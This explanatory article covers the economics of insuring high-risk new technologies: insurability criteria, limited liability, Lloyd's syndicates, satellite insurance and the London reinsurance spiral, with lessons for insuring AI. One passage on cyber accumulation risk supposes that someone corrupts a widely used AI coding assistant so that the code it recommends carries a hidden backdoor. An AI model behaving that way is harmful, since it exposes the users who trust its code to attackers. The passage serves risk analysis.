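# Insuring and Financing High-Risk New Technologies, and the Lessons for Advanced AI

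## Why some new technologies are hard to insure

An insurer charges a fixed sum, the premium, and agrees to pay for certain losses if they happen. This lets households and companies do things that might otherwise ruin them. Insurance works best for familiar dangers such as house fires, which happen often enough to count and cause losses small enough to pay for. Insurers have had more trouble with new technologies that have few past accidents to study and a small chance of an enormous one, a difficulty that advanced AI now poses too. An actuarial paper, *Contributions to the theory of the largest claim cover*, lists giant tankers, atomic power stations and jumbo jets among the risks that reached the limits of what the market could cover and that insurers could not price with confidence.

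### How insurance works

Suppose 10,000 people each own a house worth $200,000, and each house has a 1% chance of burning down in a given year. Nobody knows whose house will burn, but the group can expect about 100 fires and $20 million in losses, or $2,000 per owner. If the fires are independent, so that one fire makes no other more likely, the number will fall between 80 and 120 in roughly nineteen years out of twenty. A group of only 100 owners has the same expected loss per owner, but its losses vary much more from year to year. About one year in thirteen brings three or more fires, at least triple the expected number. The average loss becomes more predictable as the group grows because of the law of large numbers. *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, by the economist Frank Knight (1921), describes the result as converting a large possible loss into a small fixed charge. The book gives the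 example of champagne makers, who do this without an insurer. A nearly constant share of their bottles burst, so they treat the breakage as a cost and add it to the price.

An insurance premium has to be higher than the expected loss. Biener and Eling (2012), in *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets*, divide the premium into the expected loss, a margin for ordinary fluctuation, a margin for the chance that the insurer has misjudged the odds, and expenses. The margin for misjudged odds is small for house fires, but for a technology with no history it can be far larger than the rest of the premium.

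An insurance customer usually pays the first part of any loss, called the retention, and the policy pays the rest up to a limit. Large companies buy cover in layers, which together are called a tower. Each layer pays only for the part of a loss that falls between two stated amounts. Suppose a company keeps the first $5 million of any loss, one insurer covers the layer from $5 million to $25 million, and another covers the layer from $25 million to $100 million. A $60 million accident costs the company $5 million, the lower insurer $20 million and the upper insurer $35 million. A $150 million accident costs the company $55 million, because it pays its $5 million retention and the $50 million above the top of the tower.

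Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. In the standard excess-of-loss policy that Cutler and Zeckhauser analyse, the original insurer keeps the small losses and the reinsurer takes the large ones. In a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of both premiums and losses. Both arrangements spread losses across more companies, but the total those companies are willing to put at risk, known as capacity, is still finite.

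First-party insurance pays for damage to the customer's own property or business, such as a burnt factory or a week of lost sales. Liability insurance pays what the customer owes to other people, such as neighbours injured by the factory's smoke. The distinction matters because owners have their own reasons to protect a factory, insured or not, but their reasons to protect the neighbours come largely from the law, and a company can't be made to pay more than it has.

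### What a new technology lacks

All of these calculations require known odds, and a technology with few past accidents provides little data for estimating them. Economists still use Knight's distinction between "risk", where people know the distribution of outcomes either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with fires, and "uncertainty", where a case is so unusual that nobody can assemble a group of similar instances. Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* illustrates the difference with an example borrowed from Daniel Ellsberg, in which two urns each hold 20 marbles. Everyone can see that exactly one marble in the first urn is amber, so a bet on drawing amber has a fair price. Frosted glass hides the marbles in the second urn, so there is no probability from which to price the same bet.

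Insurers can sometimes cover a risk without knowing the odds. Knight noted that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would insure businesses against the postponement of a royal coronation, or guarantee the weather in a place that had no weather records. They set prices by judgment, and over many such contracts their good guesses made up for their bad ones. This works when each contract is small relative to the underwriter's whole business and the contracts are unrelated. Contracts to insure some new technologies meet neither condition, and those technologies also lack a record.

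Even once insurers have a record of incidents, it may also describe a product that no longer exists. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, noted that technical change can make an analysis of past computer security incidents misleading. Insurers short of data had set high retentions and low limits, so their policies were of little value to customers. AI is changing faster. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the length of task that an AI agent can finish unaided doubles about every four months. At that rate, a customer who keeps up with new models will end a one-year policy with a system that can handle tasks about eight times as long as the system the insurer assessed could.

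Losses are also hard to insure when they arrive together. Suppose the 10,000 houses are all in one dry forest, and each year there is a 1% chance that all of them burn and a 99% chance that none does. The expected loss is still $20 million a year, and the premium, before any margins, is still $2,000. But the insurer now pays nothing for decades and then owes $2 billion at once, equal to a hundred years of premiums. Adding more houses in the same forest makes this worse. Insurers call this accumulation risk, meaning that one event triggers claims on many policies.

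Gen Re works through a modern example. An insurer holds 10,000 cyber policies, each with a $15,000 annual premium and a $2 million limit, so it collects $150 million a year. Ordinary incidents hit about 2% of customers at an average cost of $250,000, for an expected annual loss of $50 million, which the insurer can estimate from its own records. Now suppose 4,000 of the customers use the same AI coding assistant, and someone corrupts the underlying model so that the code it recommends contains a hidden way in for attackers. No insurer has a record of such an event, so the insurer can calculate only its maximum loss, which is $8 billion (4,000 policies at $2 million each), or more than fifty years of premiums. It can reduce that maximum to $400 million by capping each policy's coverage for losses from a shared software source at $100,000. The cap protects the insurer whatever the true odds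 are, but it leaves customers to bear most of the loss.

Only 16.8% of the 994 cyber losses that Biener and colleagues studied had any link to a loss at another firm, which suggests that shared failures were the exception. But their records stop in 2009, and the AI market is far more concentrated than that history would suggest. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this dependence on a few general-purpose models is the only new problem AI brings to insurance. They see the other hard cases as old problems or problems that better security could address.

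The worst case may also be more than any insurer could cover, and past losses are a poor guide to it. Biener and colleagues judged the maximum cyber loss manageable, partly because the largest in their sample was about $13 billion. That loss came from money laundering through a Bank of China branch, not the kind of cyberattack most people fear. A report on extreme cyber risks by the Geneva Association (2023), an insurance research body, cited a Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on a payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion. The report concluded that insurers and reinsurers could not deal with the threat alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, since much of an economy-wide loss would fall outside any policy, but the gap still suggests that the worst case could far exceed past losses.

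In *Insurance and Catastrophes*, Zeckhauser (1995) objected that models built on experience often blur the probability of a loss with its size. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected cost, $1 million. An insurer of moderate size could absorb the smaller loss many times over, but the larger one would bankrupt it.

### Berliner's nine criteria

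In 1982, Baruch Berliner of the Swiss Reinsurance Company published a checklist for telling insurable risks from uninsurable ones. Researchers have since applied it to terrorism, climate, cyber and other risks. The version below follows Biener and Eling.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | 1. Randomness of loss | Losses are independent and predictable |
| | 2. Maximum possible loss | The insurer can survive it |
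| | 3. Average loss per event | Moderate |
| | 4. Loss exposure | Large |
| | 5. Information asymmetry | Moral hazard and adverse selection are not excessive |
| Market | 6. Premium | Covers the insurer's costs, and customers can afford it |
| | 7. Cover limits | Acceptable to customers |
| Societal | 8. Public policy | The cover fits society's values |
| | 9. Legal restrictions | The law allows the cover |

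Biener and Eling changed two of Berliner's criteria. For "loss exposure", they require a large pool of insured parties, whereas Berliner required losses to be frequent, which rare catastrophes by definition are not. For the premium, Biener and Eling require that it cover the insurer's costs. Berliner was stricter and required a sufficient return on the insurer's capital.

*AIDS and the Limits of Insurability* observes that the criteria are not all independent of one another, and in practice an insurer often meets one at the expense of another. Gen Re's $100,000 limit, for example, helps meet the second criterion but makes the seventh harder to meet, because a customer facing a $2 million loss may see little reason to buy the policy. The list is therefore better for identifying why a risk is hard to insure than for scoring it, although people do use it for scoring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s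 Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) concludes that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria outright.

The fifth criterion covers two problems that arise when customers know more than their insurer. One is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers tend to buy the most insurance when insurers cannot tell them apart from safer ones. For example, suppose half the firms in an industry have a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss and the other half have a 3% chance. An insurer that cannot distinguish them charges everyone the average expected loss, $20,000 a year. The safer firms, whose expected loss is only $10,000, may find this too expensive and leave. If they do, the insurer has to charge the rest $30,000.

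Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. A warehouse owner with full theft cover may stop paying for a night guard. Insurers respond with retentions, inspections and lower premiums for careful customers, but inspections and discounts work only if the insurer can see what the customer does. Knight thought moral hazard did more than the uniqueness of business ventures to explain why so few of them are insurable. A venture's outcome depends on the decisions of the person running it, which outsiders can't check. Much the same is true of a company's decisions about how thoroughly to test a new AI model.

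### When the firm cannot pay

Buyers of insurance also face a difficulty, which begins with company law. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Knight pointed out that this rule moves any further loss from the owners to the creditors. After an industrial disaster, the creditors include the people the company has injured.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to safety. A party is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, because either takes everything. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the harm. Society does best with the level of care that minimises

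*x + p(x)L*.

An uninsured firm that looks only at its expected costs, and whose assets *A* are smaller than *L*, will minimise

*x + p(x)A*.

Each extra dollar of care now saves the firm less than it saves society, so the firm spends less on care than would be best for society. If its assets are low enough, it takes no care at all. It may also enter a business that it ought to stay out of. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

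The same thing happens to large companies if the harm is large enough. Take a firm with $10 billion in assets whose technology has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year, but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year. Suppose that spending $50 million a year would remove the risk. This would be worthwhile for society, but the firm will not spend $50 million to save $10 million. The spending would make financial sense for the firm only if its assets exceeded $50 billion.

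Changing the legal rule would not solve the problem in this example either. Under strict liability the firm owes damages whether or not it was at fault, while under a negligence rule it owes nothing if it took proper care. Shavell showed that the negligence rule gives a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely, but this firm would still be comparing $50 million with $10 million.

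The firm will not want insurance either, because a fair premium for full cover would be $100 million a year, of which $90 million would pay for harm that the firm would never have borne. In Shavell's model, parties that are indifferent to risk buy no insurance. Parties that dislike risk buy full cover only if their assets exceed a certain level, assuming the insurer can observe how much care they take.

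The economist Randolph Beard objected to this reasoning in 1990, pointing out that a bankrupt firm would have lost the money it spent on safety to its victims anyway, so limited assets make safety slightly cheaper for the firm. Shavell replied that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely, and at a 0.1% chance of disaster it lowers the cost of safety by at most a tenth of a cent per dollar. A firm whose managers fear bankruptcy would also spend more than the $10 million figure suggests, but only a very strong fear would raise its spending to $50 million. Empirical evidence also supports the original reasoning. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites research on environmental liability, including Judson Boomhower's study of drilling companies, as strong evidence that firms respond to the cap on what they can lose and that compulsory insurance can help.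 Trout works for a company that insures AI but did not conduct these studies.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies, compulsory insurance and barring firms that hold too few assets. Both can shut out firms whose activity would have been worthwhile. In the example, a law requiring full cover would make the firm bear the whole $100 million. The firm would pay for the $50 million safety measure if the insurer could verify it and lower the premium accordingly. Otherwise the premium would be the same either way, and the firm would not pay for the measure. The law would achieve nothing unless someone were willing to sell $100 billion of cover.

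Any arrangement for such a technology therefore has to compensate victims after a disaster, price the risk beforehand, and give someone who can reduce the risk a reason to do so. An arrangement can do one of these without the others. For example, a government that promised to pay every claim and charged nothing for it would compensate victims but give the firm no new reason to reduce the risk.

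## How syndicates divide one large risk

Merchants needed a way to survive the loss of a ship long before anyone kept the records needed to price the risk. One early solution was the bottomry loan, a version of which appears in the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws from almost four thousand years ago. A ship's master borrowed money against the ship and owed nothing if it sank. If it came home, he had to repay the loan with interest or give the lender the ship.

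The interest on such a loan covered both the use of the money and the risk that the ship would sink. If one ship in ten sinks and a safe loan of the same length earns 5%, a lender who puts £1,000 into each voyage has to collect about £1,167 from each ship that arrives to match the safe loan, because nine repayments have to make up for ten loans. Of the £167 charge, £50 is ordinary interest and £117 is in effect an insurance premium.

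Marine underwriters sold protection separately from loans. They took the premium at the start and paid only if the ship sank, so a merchant who already had the money for a voyage could buy the protection alone. The underwriter did not have to hand over £1,000 in advance and could leave that wealth invested elsewhere while it backed the promise. But the merchant now had to worry about whether the underwriter could find the money after a loss, whereas a bottomry lender had already paid by the time the ship sank.

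### The slip and the syndicate

In late seventeenth-century London, shipowners looked for underwriters in Edward Lloyd's coffee house. *The London Market Excess of Loss Spiral* (Bell, 2014) describes how brokers walked around the room with a slip, a short summary of the ship and the voyage. People willing to take part of the risk signed under the text, which is where the word "underwriter" comes from. Parliament made Lloyd's a corporation in 1871. The corporation runs a market in which its members sell insurance, but it sells none itself. For most of Lloyd's history, the members were wealthy individuals, known as Names, who over time grouped themselves into syndicates. A managing agent runs each syndicate and employs the underwriters who accept risks for it.

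A modern placement still follows the coffee-house routine. When a company wants $100 million of cover for a satellite launch, its broker writes up the risk on a slip and takes it first to a lead underwriter, usually someone with a reputation in that kind of business. The lead studies the rocket and the satellite, negotiates the price and terms, and takes a percentage of the risk. The broker then shows the slip to other syndicates and insurance companies, which normally accept the lead's price and terms and decide only how large a share they want. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2019), a US research organisation, a broker may approach as many as 40 insurers for one satellite programme. The broker scales every share down if they add up to more than $100 million, but if they fall short, the company has to pay more or go without part of the cover.

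Say the lead sets the premium at 8% of the limit and six syndicates fill the slip. Leaving out the broker's commission and any retention, the money divides like this:

| Syndicate | Share | Premium received | Pays after a $40m loss | Pays after a total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (lead) | 20% | $1.60m | $8.0m | $20m |
| B | 25% | $2.00m | $10.0m | $25m |
| C | 20% | $1.60m | $8.0m | $20m |
| D | 15% | $1.20m | $6.0m | $15m |
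| E | 12% | $0.96m | $4.8m | $12m |
| F | 8% | $0.64m | $3.2m | $8m |
| Total | 100% | $8.00m | $40.0m | $100m |

The syndicates' liability is several, not joint, so each owes only its own share. If syndicate F has run out of money when the rocket explodes, the other five pay $92 million between them, and the customer can't claim the missing $8 million from syndicate A. Under joint liability the customer could claim the whole $100 million from A, so A would have to check every other syndicate's finances before signing. Several liability avoids this and makes it practical to bring in dozens of small insurers. The drawback is that the customer bears the risk of one of them failing, although Lloyd's keeps a Central Fund for members who cannot pay. Liability is several inside a syndicate too, so a member with 1% of syndicate A owes $200,000 after a total loss.

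Small shares also let a syndicate pool launches, much as an insurer pools houses. Suppose each launch has a 5% chance of failure, roughly the industry's rate since 2000 according to DCD's *Paying the premium* (2024), a trade-press article on space insurance. A syndicate that insures one $100 million launch alone has an expected loss of $5 million and a 5% chance of paying $100 million. If it instead insures a tenth of each of ten such launches, its expected loss is the same, but its chance of paying $30 million or more is only a little over 1%, provided the launches fail independently.

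Most of the people and companies that supply the money at Lloyd's leave the choice of risks to the managing agent, who can in turn authorize an outside specialist, called a coverholder, to sell policies on the syndicate's behalf within written limits. Some AI liability policies reach customers this way. Delegation gives a syndicate expertise it lacks, which is most useful when the technology is new. It also creates a moral hazard, because a coverholder who earns commission on every sale has a reason to sell policies that the syndicate would have refused. The syndicate therefore has to audit the coverholder's work or tie the commission to profit.

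### Sixty years of insuring satellites

Satellite insurance began with almost no record of launches or failures. In 1965 Lloyd's syndicates insured Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite circles in step with the Earth's rotation. They covered only physical damage before launch, which excluded the launch itself, the most dangerous part, and the owner never made a claim. Insurers soon took more risks. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Update of the Space and Launch Insurance Industry* (1998), aviation specialists sold the early policies at low premiums and paid claims on very little evidence. A run of failures around 1970 cost them heavily, and brokers began to hire space experts.

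The best-known losses came in 1984, when the space shuttle Challenger released two communications satellites, Westar VI and Palapa B2, and a motor failed on each, stranding both in uselessly low orbits. Insurers paid $180 million and became the owners of the satellites. The insurers then covered the cost of a rescue, according to *On-orbit satellite servicing, insurance and lessons of Palapa B2 and Westar 6* (Parker, 2015). The shuttle Discovery brought both satellites home that November, and refurbishing and relaunching them let the insurers recoup about $50 million. Before the rescue, NASA and the insurers said they hoped it would hold down the cost of launch insurance, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

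By 1986 space insurers had paid out nearly $300 million more than they had collected, and they raised premiums above 30% of the insured value. Some satellite owners went without cover. Insurers then became profitable again, which attracted new money. By the early 1990s premiums had fallen to between 15% and 20%, and the most cover available for a single launch rose from $150 million in 1987 to as much as $1 billion in early 1998. That January the operator PanAmSat bought a $4 billion insurance package at about 14.5%, which included launches on two rockets that had never flown. One of them, the Delta 3, failed on its first flight and destroyed a PanAmSat satellite. The Federal Aviation Administration expected claims for 1998 to reach nearly $1 billion, and thought market forces influenced rates as much as actuarial tables did.

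In June 1998, underwriters charged premiums of 15% to 17% for established American and European rockets and 25% for China's Long March 3B. They generally regarded ten successful launches as enough to prove a new design. This is weak evidence, because a rocket that fails one time in ten has a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

The cycle has since repeated. In 2023 claims came to about $1 billion against premiums of $557 million, according to the Hindustan Times' *Do tourists going to space need insurance?*. The operator Viasat claimed $420 million, three-quarters of a year's premiums for the world market, for a satellite whose reflector had failed to deploy properly. Several insurers left and some others doubled their prices. Insurance Insider's *SpainSat loss jolts space insurance market after brief return to profit* (2026) describes how the higher prices then drew in new insurers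 just before the loss of SpainSat NG II, a Spanish military satellite. Insurance News BD's *Space insurance market soars amid commercialization boom* (2026) reports that the satellite was insured for about $400 million.

David Wade, an underwriter at the Lloyd's space insurer Atrium, told DCD he would like to see about fifty launches a year, with $20 million of his capacity on each and one failure among them. He was seeing perhaps twenty, mostly with smaller sums at stake, plus one giant satellite that needed $40 million from him because every insurer had to take a large share to cover it. Splitting a satellite among thirty insurers protects each of them from ruin, but it can't give them thousands of independent launches to average over. Even separate satellites may share a fault. The operator SES, for example, claimed $472 million for four satellites of the same design with the same power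 problem.

Space companies are in early talks with insurers about cover for AI data centers in orbit, according to *Space Startups Seek Insurance for Orbital AI Data Centers* (Sriram and Denham, 2026). An executive quoted in The News International's *Why space startups need insurance for orbital AI data centers* said the talks were about whether anyone could model the risk, not yet about the premium. By November 2026, US regulators had cleared SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for such a network, while the world's space insurers had well under $1 billion of capacity, according to *SpaceX's million-satellite license* (Sellers, 2026). Most of those satellites may never need insurance, because operators of large fleets in low orbit usually rely on spares instead once the satellites are up.

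### When the lowest estimate wins

Competition among underwriters creates the winner's curse, in which the underwriter who most underestimates a risk tends to win the business. Suppose five underwriters quote to lead a policy whose true expected loss is $5 million. Their estimates are $3 million, $4 million, $5 million, $6 million and $7 million, which are right on average. Each adds 20% for expenses and profit. The broker picks the lowest quote, $3.6 million, which is $1.4 million less than the expected loss. More bidders make this worse, because the lowest of twenty estimates is usually further from the truth than the lowest of five. A careful underwriter allows for this by adding a larger margin for misjudged odds.

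A subscription market has some protection against underpricing, because the lead takes only about a fifth of the risk and the broker has to find followers for the rest. In the example, the other four underwriters all put the expected loss at $4 million or more. If they trusted their own figures, they would refuse to follow at $3.6 million, and the broker would have to offer a higher price.

Followers often do not work out their own figures, though. Having thirty insurers each study the same rocket would be wasteful, and the lead has money at stake and probably knows more. But if the followers copy the lead, the thirty signatures on the slip reflect only one opinion, and every insurer repeats any mistake the lead makes. Underwriters are most tempted to copy when capacity is plentiful and they are short of premiums. *Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it*, an article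 in StrategicRisk (2008), recalls that some underwriters on the insurance programme that included the Piper Alpha oil platform were not even marine specialists. In Insurance Day's *Hedges describes 1980's XoL market as "blind leading the blind"*, a senior marine reinsurer applies that phrase to the Lloyd's excess-of-loss market. These recollections from inside the trade do not measure how common copying was, but the losses that followed are well documented.

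### The London spiral

The trouble began when a lot of new money came into Lloyd's. Lloyd's had lowered the minimum wealth it required of a Name, and a bank guarantee secured on a house could count towards that minimum. According to Bell, the number of Names rose from 6,001 in 1970 to a peak of 34,218 in 1989. The extra capacity pushed prices down, and underwriters looking for premiums turned to excess-of-loss reinsurance, which covers other insurers' large losses. Between 1983 and 1988, Lloyd's total premiums grew by 61%, while its excess-of-loss premiums grew by 201%.

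The reinsurers also bought protection, mostly from one another, because few firms outside London would sell it. Their contracts covered whole portfolios, so an underwriter could not tell whether the risks he was accepting included one he had already transferred to another reinsurer.

Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the Lloyd's Market* reproduces a small example from an inquiry into one group of syndicates. Insurers X and Y each keep the first $1 million of any loss and buy $9 million of cover above that from the other. X then suffers a $3 million loss on a policy it sold. It keeps $1 million and claims $2 million from Y. Y keeps $1 million and claims the other $1 million from X. But X has already kept its $1 million of this loss, so it claims the money back from Y, and Y, which has also kept its share, claims it from X again.

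| Stage | New claim on X | X's total payments | X then claims from Y | Y's total payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | $3m | $3m | $2m | $2m |
| First return | $1m | $4m | $1m | $3m |
| Second return | $1m | $5m | $1m | $4m |
| Third to sixth returns | $1m each time | $9m | $1m each time | $8m |
| Seventh return | $1m | $10m | $1m | $9m |
| Eighth return | $1m | $11m | Nothing: cover used up | $9m |

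A $3 million loss has produced $20 million of payments, almost all of which cancel out. X has paid $11 million and recovered $9 million, for a net loss of $2 million, and Y has lost $1 million. X lost twice as much as it meant to, even though it had bought cover worth three times the original loss.

Bain's explanation is that a closed market can absorb only the sum of its members' retentions. X and Y had agreed to keep $1 million each, so nobody had agreed to bear the third million, however much reinsurance they sold each other. Whichever insurer ran out of reinsurance first had to bear it. X could have avoided the loss by buying more reinsurance, but Y would then have had to bear it.

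In a larger example of Bain's, 200 insurers share the risk on a $1.2 billion oil rig. Each intends to keep $1 million and reinsures the rest, mainly with the others, while 100 outside firms take part of the lower layers. Fifty of the 200 buy $5 million of reinsurance and the other 150 buy $10 million. A $300 million loss generates $600 million of claims. Another $1 million of damage takes total claims to just over $1.3 billion, because the outside firms have reached their limits and the extra claims circulate among the insurers until some insurer's reinsurance runs out. The next $250 million of damage falls entirely on the 50 firms with less reinsurance. By then each of them has lost $6 million, while the other 150 have lost only $1 million each.

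This upset the usual way of pricing layers. Reinsurers normally charge less for high layers because few losses reach them. In the spiral, a loss that the retentions and the outsiders didn't absorb reached nearly the highest layers, so those layers should have cost about as much as the ones below. Underwriters kept selling them cheaply, and some thought them almost free of risk. Others saw the mistake and profited by accepting risks in the lower layers and reinsuring them in the higher ones for less than they had been paid. This was another case of the winner's curse, because the high-layer business went to the underwriters who least understood it.

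For a few years, no loss was large enough to expose this. Then a storm hit England and northern France in October 1987, and in July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 men. Piper Alpha's insured loss of about $1.4 billion led to 43,000 claims on 11,500 reinsurance policies within the spiral. Bell cites an estimate that gross claims reached $15 billion, more than ten times the original loss. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, Hurricane Hugo and an explosion at a Texas chemical plant followed in 1989, and another major storm hit Europe in January 1990.

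Apart from handling costs, the circulating claims did not increase the insurers' combined loss from Piper Alpha, which remained $1.4 billion. But the spiral concentrated losses. Bain cites an estimate that Lloyd's bore 36% of the cost of Hurricane Hugo, although an independent study had put its likely share of a major US storm at about 15%. The spiral also left Lloyd's syndicates short of cash, because new rules gave them seven days to pay a claim, but they typically waited about 28 days to recover the money from their own reinsurers. By October 1989 the worst-hit syndicates were asking their Names for money.

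### What the Names lost, and what Lloyd's changed

Names had several liability, so they never owed another member's share, but their liability was also unlimited, so they could lose everything they owned paying their own. A Name with a one-thousandth share of a syndicate that lost £300 million would owe £300,000, and some of the newer Names had only modest means. Lloyd's accounts ran three years behind, so people went on joining while the losses built up.

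The Names also could not easily leave. A syndicate normally closed its books on a year by paying a later syndicate to take over the remaining claims. By the late 1980s, the spiral and a surge of American asbestos and pollution claims on old policies had made many of those remaining claims impossible to price, so the years stayed open and their Names remained liable. Lloyd's lost about £8 billion on the years 1988 to 1992. Analysts cited by Bain estimate that certain syndicates lost about £3.5 billion on catastrophe reinsurance from 1989 to 1992, so the spiral accounted for a large part of the losses but not all of them. About 4,000 Names went bankrupt, and by 1993 roughly half of all Names were suing Lloyd's agents and underwriters.

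In 1992, a committee led by Sir David Walker, an independent member of Lloyd's governing council, investigated the spiral at Lloyd's request. It found plenty of poor underwriting and weak supervision, but no fraud or conspiracy. Lloyd's had monitored syndicates by their premium income, but when prices are falling, a syndicate can collect less money while taking on far more risk. The committee wanted higher standards for agents, closer supervision of underwriters and better data.

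Lloyd's itself nearly ran out of money. Its Central Fund fell from £800 million in 1993 to £21 million in 1995. In 1996 it moved the liabilities from 1992 and earlier into a new reinsurer, Equitas, whose £14.7 billion fund came partly from the Names. Lloyd's offered the Names £2.8 billion towards their combined bill of £5.9 billion if they gave up their lawsuits, and about 95% accepted. Reinsurers had already begun to insist on larger retentions and to exclude the kind of business that fed the spiral. These changes make another spiral less likely, but Bell argues that any excess-of-loss market can produce one, because reinsurers will always want reinsurance and only a limited number of firms can sell it.

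Insurers at Lloyd's also still compete with one another. Dyson and Shaikh (2026), in *More Lloyd's insurers report underwriting losses as market gets tougher*, found that Lloyd's as a whole made an underwriting profit in 2025, with claims and expenses equal to 87.6% of premiums. But prices were falling in many lines, and five groups of managing agents lost money on underwriting, up from one the year before.

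The most lasting reform changed who bears the losses. In 1994 Lloyd's admitted companies with limited liability as members, and by 2012 they supplied 97% of its capacity. Policyholders can now rarely fall back on a Name's house and savings, so they depend on how much capital Lloyd's makes its members set aside before a loss.

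## How capital limits the cover and sets the price

Suppose an insurer sells a policy against a $10 billion loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. It will pay an average of $100 million a year. If it charges exactly that and has no other money, it needs a century of premiums to pay one claim, and the claim may come in the first year. Investors (at Lloyd's, the members) therefore have to put up the rest beforehand, and this money is the insurer's capital. They get it back with a profit if claims are low, and lose some or all of it if claims are high.

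Regulators in Britain and the European Union require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year, meaning one so bad that the chance of a worse one is only 0.5%. Few insurers have 200 years of useful records, so they typically simulate, say, 100,000 versions of the coming year, rank them by loss and use the 500th worst. The result depends heavily on the modellers' assumptions about how often losses happen and whether they happen together. Even with a perfect model, an insurer that held only the minimum would have almost a 10% chance of at least one worse year in two decades.

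### What capital adds to the price

Let *E* be the expected loss, *V* the largest loss the insurer must be able to survive, *r* the yearly return that investors demand and *P* the premium. The premium counts towards *V*, so investors have to supply only *V − P*. At the end of the year the insurer has *V − E* left on average, and this must equal what the investors put in plus their return:

*V − E = (1 + r)(V − P)*

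Rearranging gives the premium:

*P = (E + rV)/(1 + r)*

This leaves out expenses and any interest the insurer earns on the money it holds. With *r* at 8%, the policy above costs ($100 million + $800 million)/1.08, or about $833 million, more than eight times its expected loss. Investors supply the other $9.17 billion, and $733 million of the premium is their return on it.

If the insurer sells 100 such policies on unrelated risks, it needs only enough money to pay four claims, rather than the $1 trillion it would take to pay all 100. The chance of five or more claims in one year is 0.34%, which is within the 0.5% that the standard tolerates. The premium therefore falls to about $122 million per policy.

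The saving depends entirely on the customers' losses being independent. If all 100 customers rely on one component that either works or fails for all of them, the expected loss is the same as before, but the insurer must be able to pay all 100 claims at once.

| | One policy alone | 100 independent policies | 100 policies that fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (*E*) | $0.1bn | $10bn | $10bn |
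| Loss to survive (*V*) | $10bn | $40bn | $1,000bn |
| Capital from investors | $9.2bn | $27.8bn | $916.7bn |
| Total premium | $0.83bn | $12.2bn | $83.3bn |
| Premium per policy | $833m | $122m | $833m |

The price per policy is back to its original level, and the insurer now has to find investors willing to risk $917 billion. The figures for companies that build on the same AI model fall somewhere between those in the last two columns.

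The formula also shows how much capital a given price can support. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit. With *r* at 8%, a premium of 0.5% pays for holding less than seven cents of capital per dollar of cover, even if nobody ever claims. Such prices make sense only if very few customers will claim their full limit in the same year.

### How Lloyd's sets its members' capital

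Each year, the managing agent of every syndicate sends Lloyd's a business plan and a calculation of the capital the syndicate needs. Agents with an approved model of their own use it, and the others use a standard one. The regulatory test covers losses over one year, but Lloyd's bases members' capital on a stricter figure, the 1-in-200 loss over the whole life of the policies (*Member Capital Guidance*, 2026). The difference is largest for liability cover, where claims can keep growing for decades, as they did with asbestos.

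Lloyd's then adds 35% and divides the total among the members. If a syndicate's 1-in-200 figure is £200 million, the uplift takes it to £270 million, and a member with a tenth of the syndicate has to provide about £27 million. The actual calculation also counts the member's older policies and gives credit for spreading money across syndicates whose losses are unlikely to coincide. Lloyd's checks every quarter that members still have enough.

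A syndicate pays claims first from the premiums it has collected and then from its members' own funds. If a member's funds run out, Lloyd's can draw on the Central Fund, to which all members contribute, but it doesn't have to. Lloyd's (2026) reported total capital, reserves and subordinated loans of £48.4 billion at the end of June, and the market as a whole had about twice the capital that regulation required. Lloyd's central resources were five times their own separate requirement, whereas in 1995 the Central Fund had nearly run out.

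### A disaster outside the test

The 35% uplift gives some protection if the model is slightly wrong, but much less if the 1-in-200 figure omits the disaster.

If the yearly chance of a loss on the same $10 billion policy fell to 0.4%, an insurer that sold only this policy would pay nothing in 99.6% of years. Its 1-in-200 loss would therefore be zero, and the standard might require no capital for it beyond the small fixed minimum that applies to every insurer. An insurer that held the full $10 billion would have to charge $778 million. A competitor that held only the minimum could charge little more than the expected loss of $40 million and take all the business, but it would have perhaps $50 million to pay a $10 billion claim.

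The same problem exists in larger portfolios, but it is harder to see. Suppose the insurer with 100 independent policies also takes on a 0.4% chance of a $500 billion disaster. That uses up most of the 0.5% chance of failure that the standard allows, so the insurer has to make failure from its ordinary policies less likely. It now needs enough to cover five ordinary losses instead of four, and *V* rises from $40 billion to $50 billion. *V* would rise by the same $10 billion if the disaster cost $5 trillion.

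Guidelines from Lloyd's partly close this gap. Under them, a syndicate's 1-in-500 claims should not exceed its 1-in-200 claims by more than 35%, unless Lloyd's agrees to an exception. The insurer in the example would fail badly, since its 1-in-500 loss is the $500 billion disaster. But if the chance of that disaster were 0.1%, the insurer would pass, because its 1-in-500 loss would be $50 billion, 25% more than its 1-in-200 loss of $40 billion. Any test that checks only particular points in the loss distribution can miss a much larger loss that is rarer than those points.

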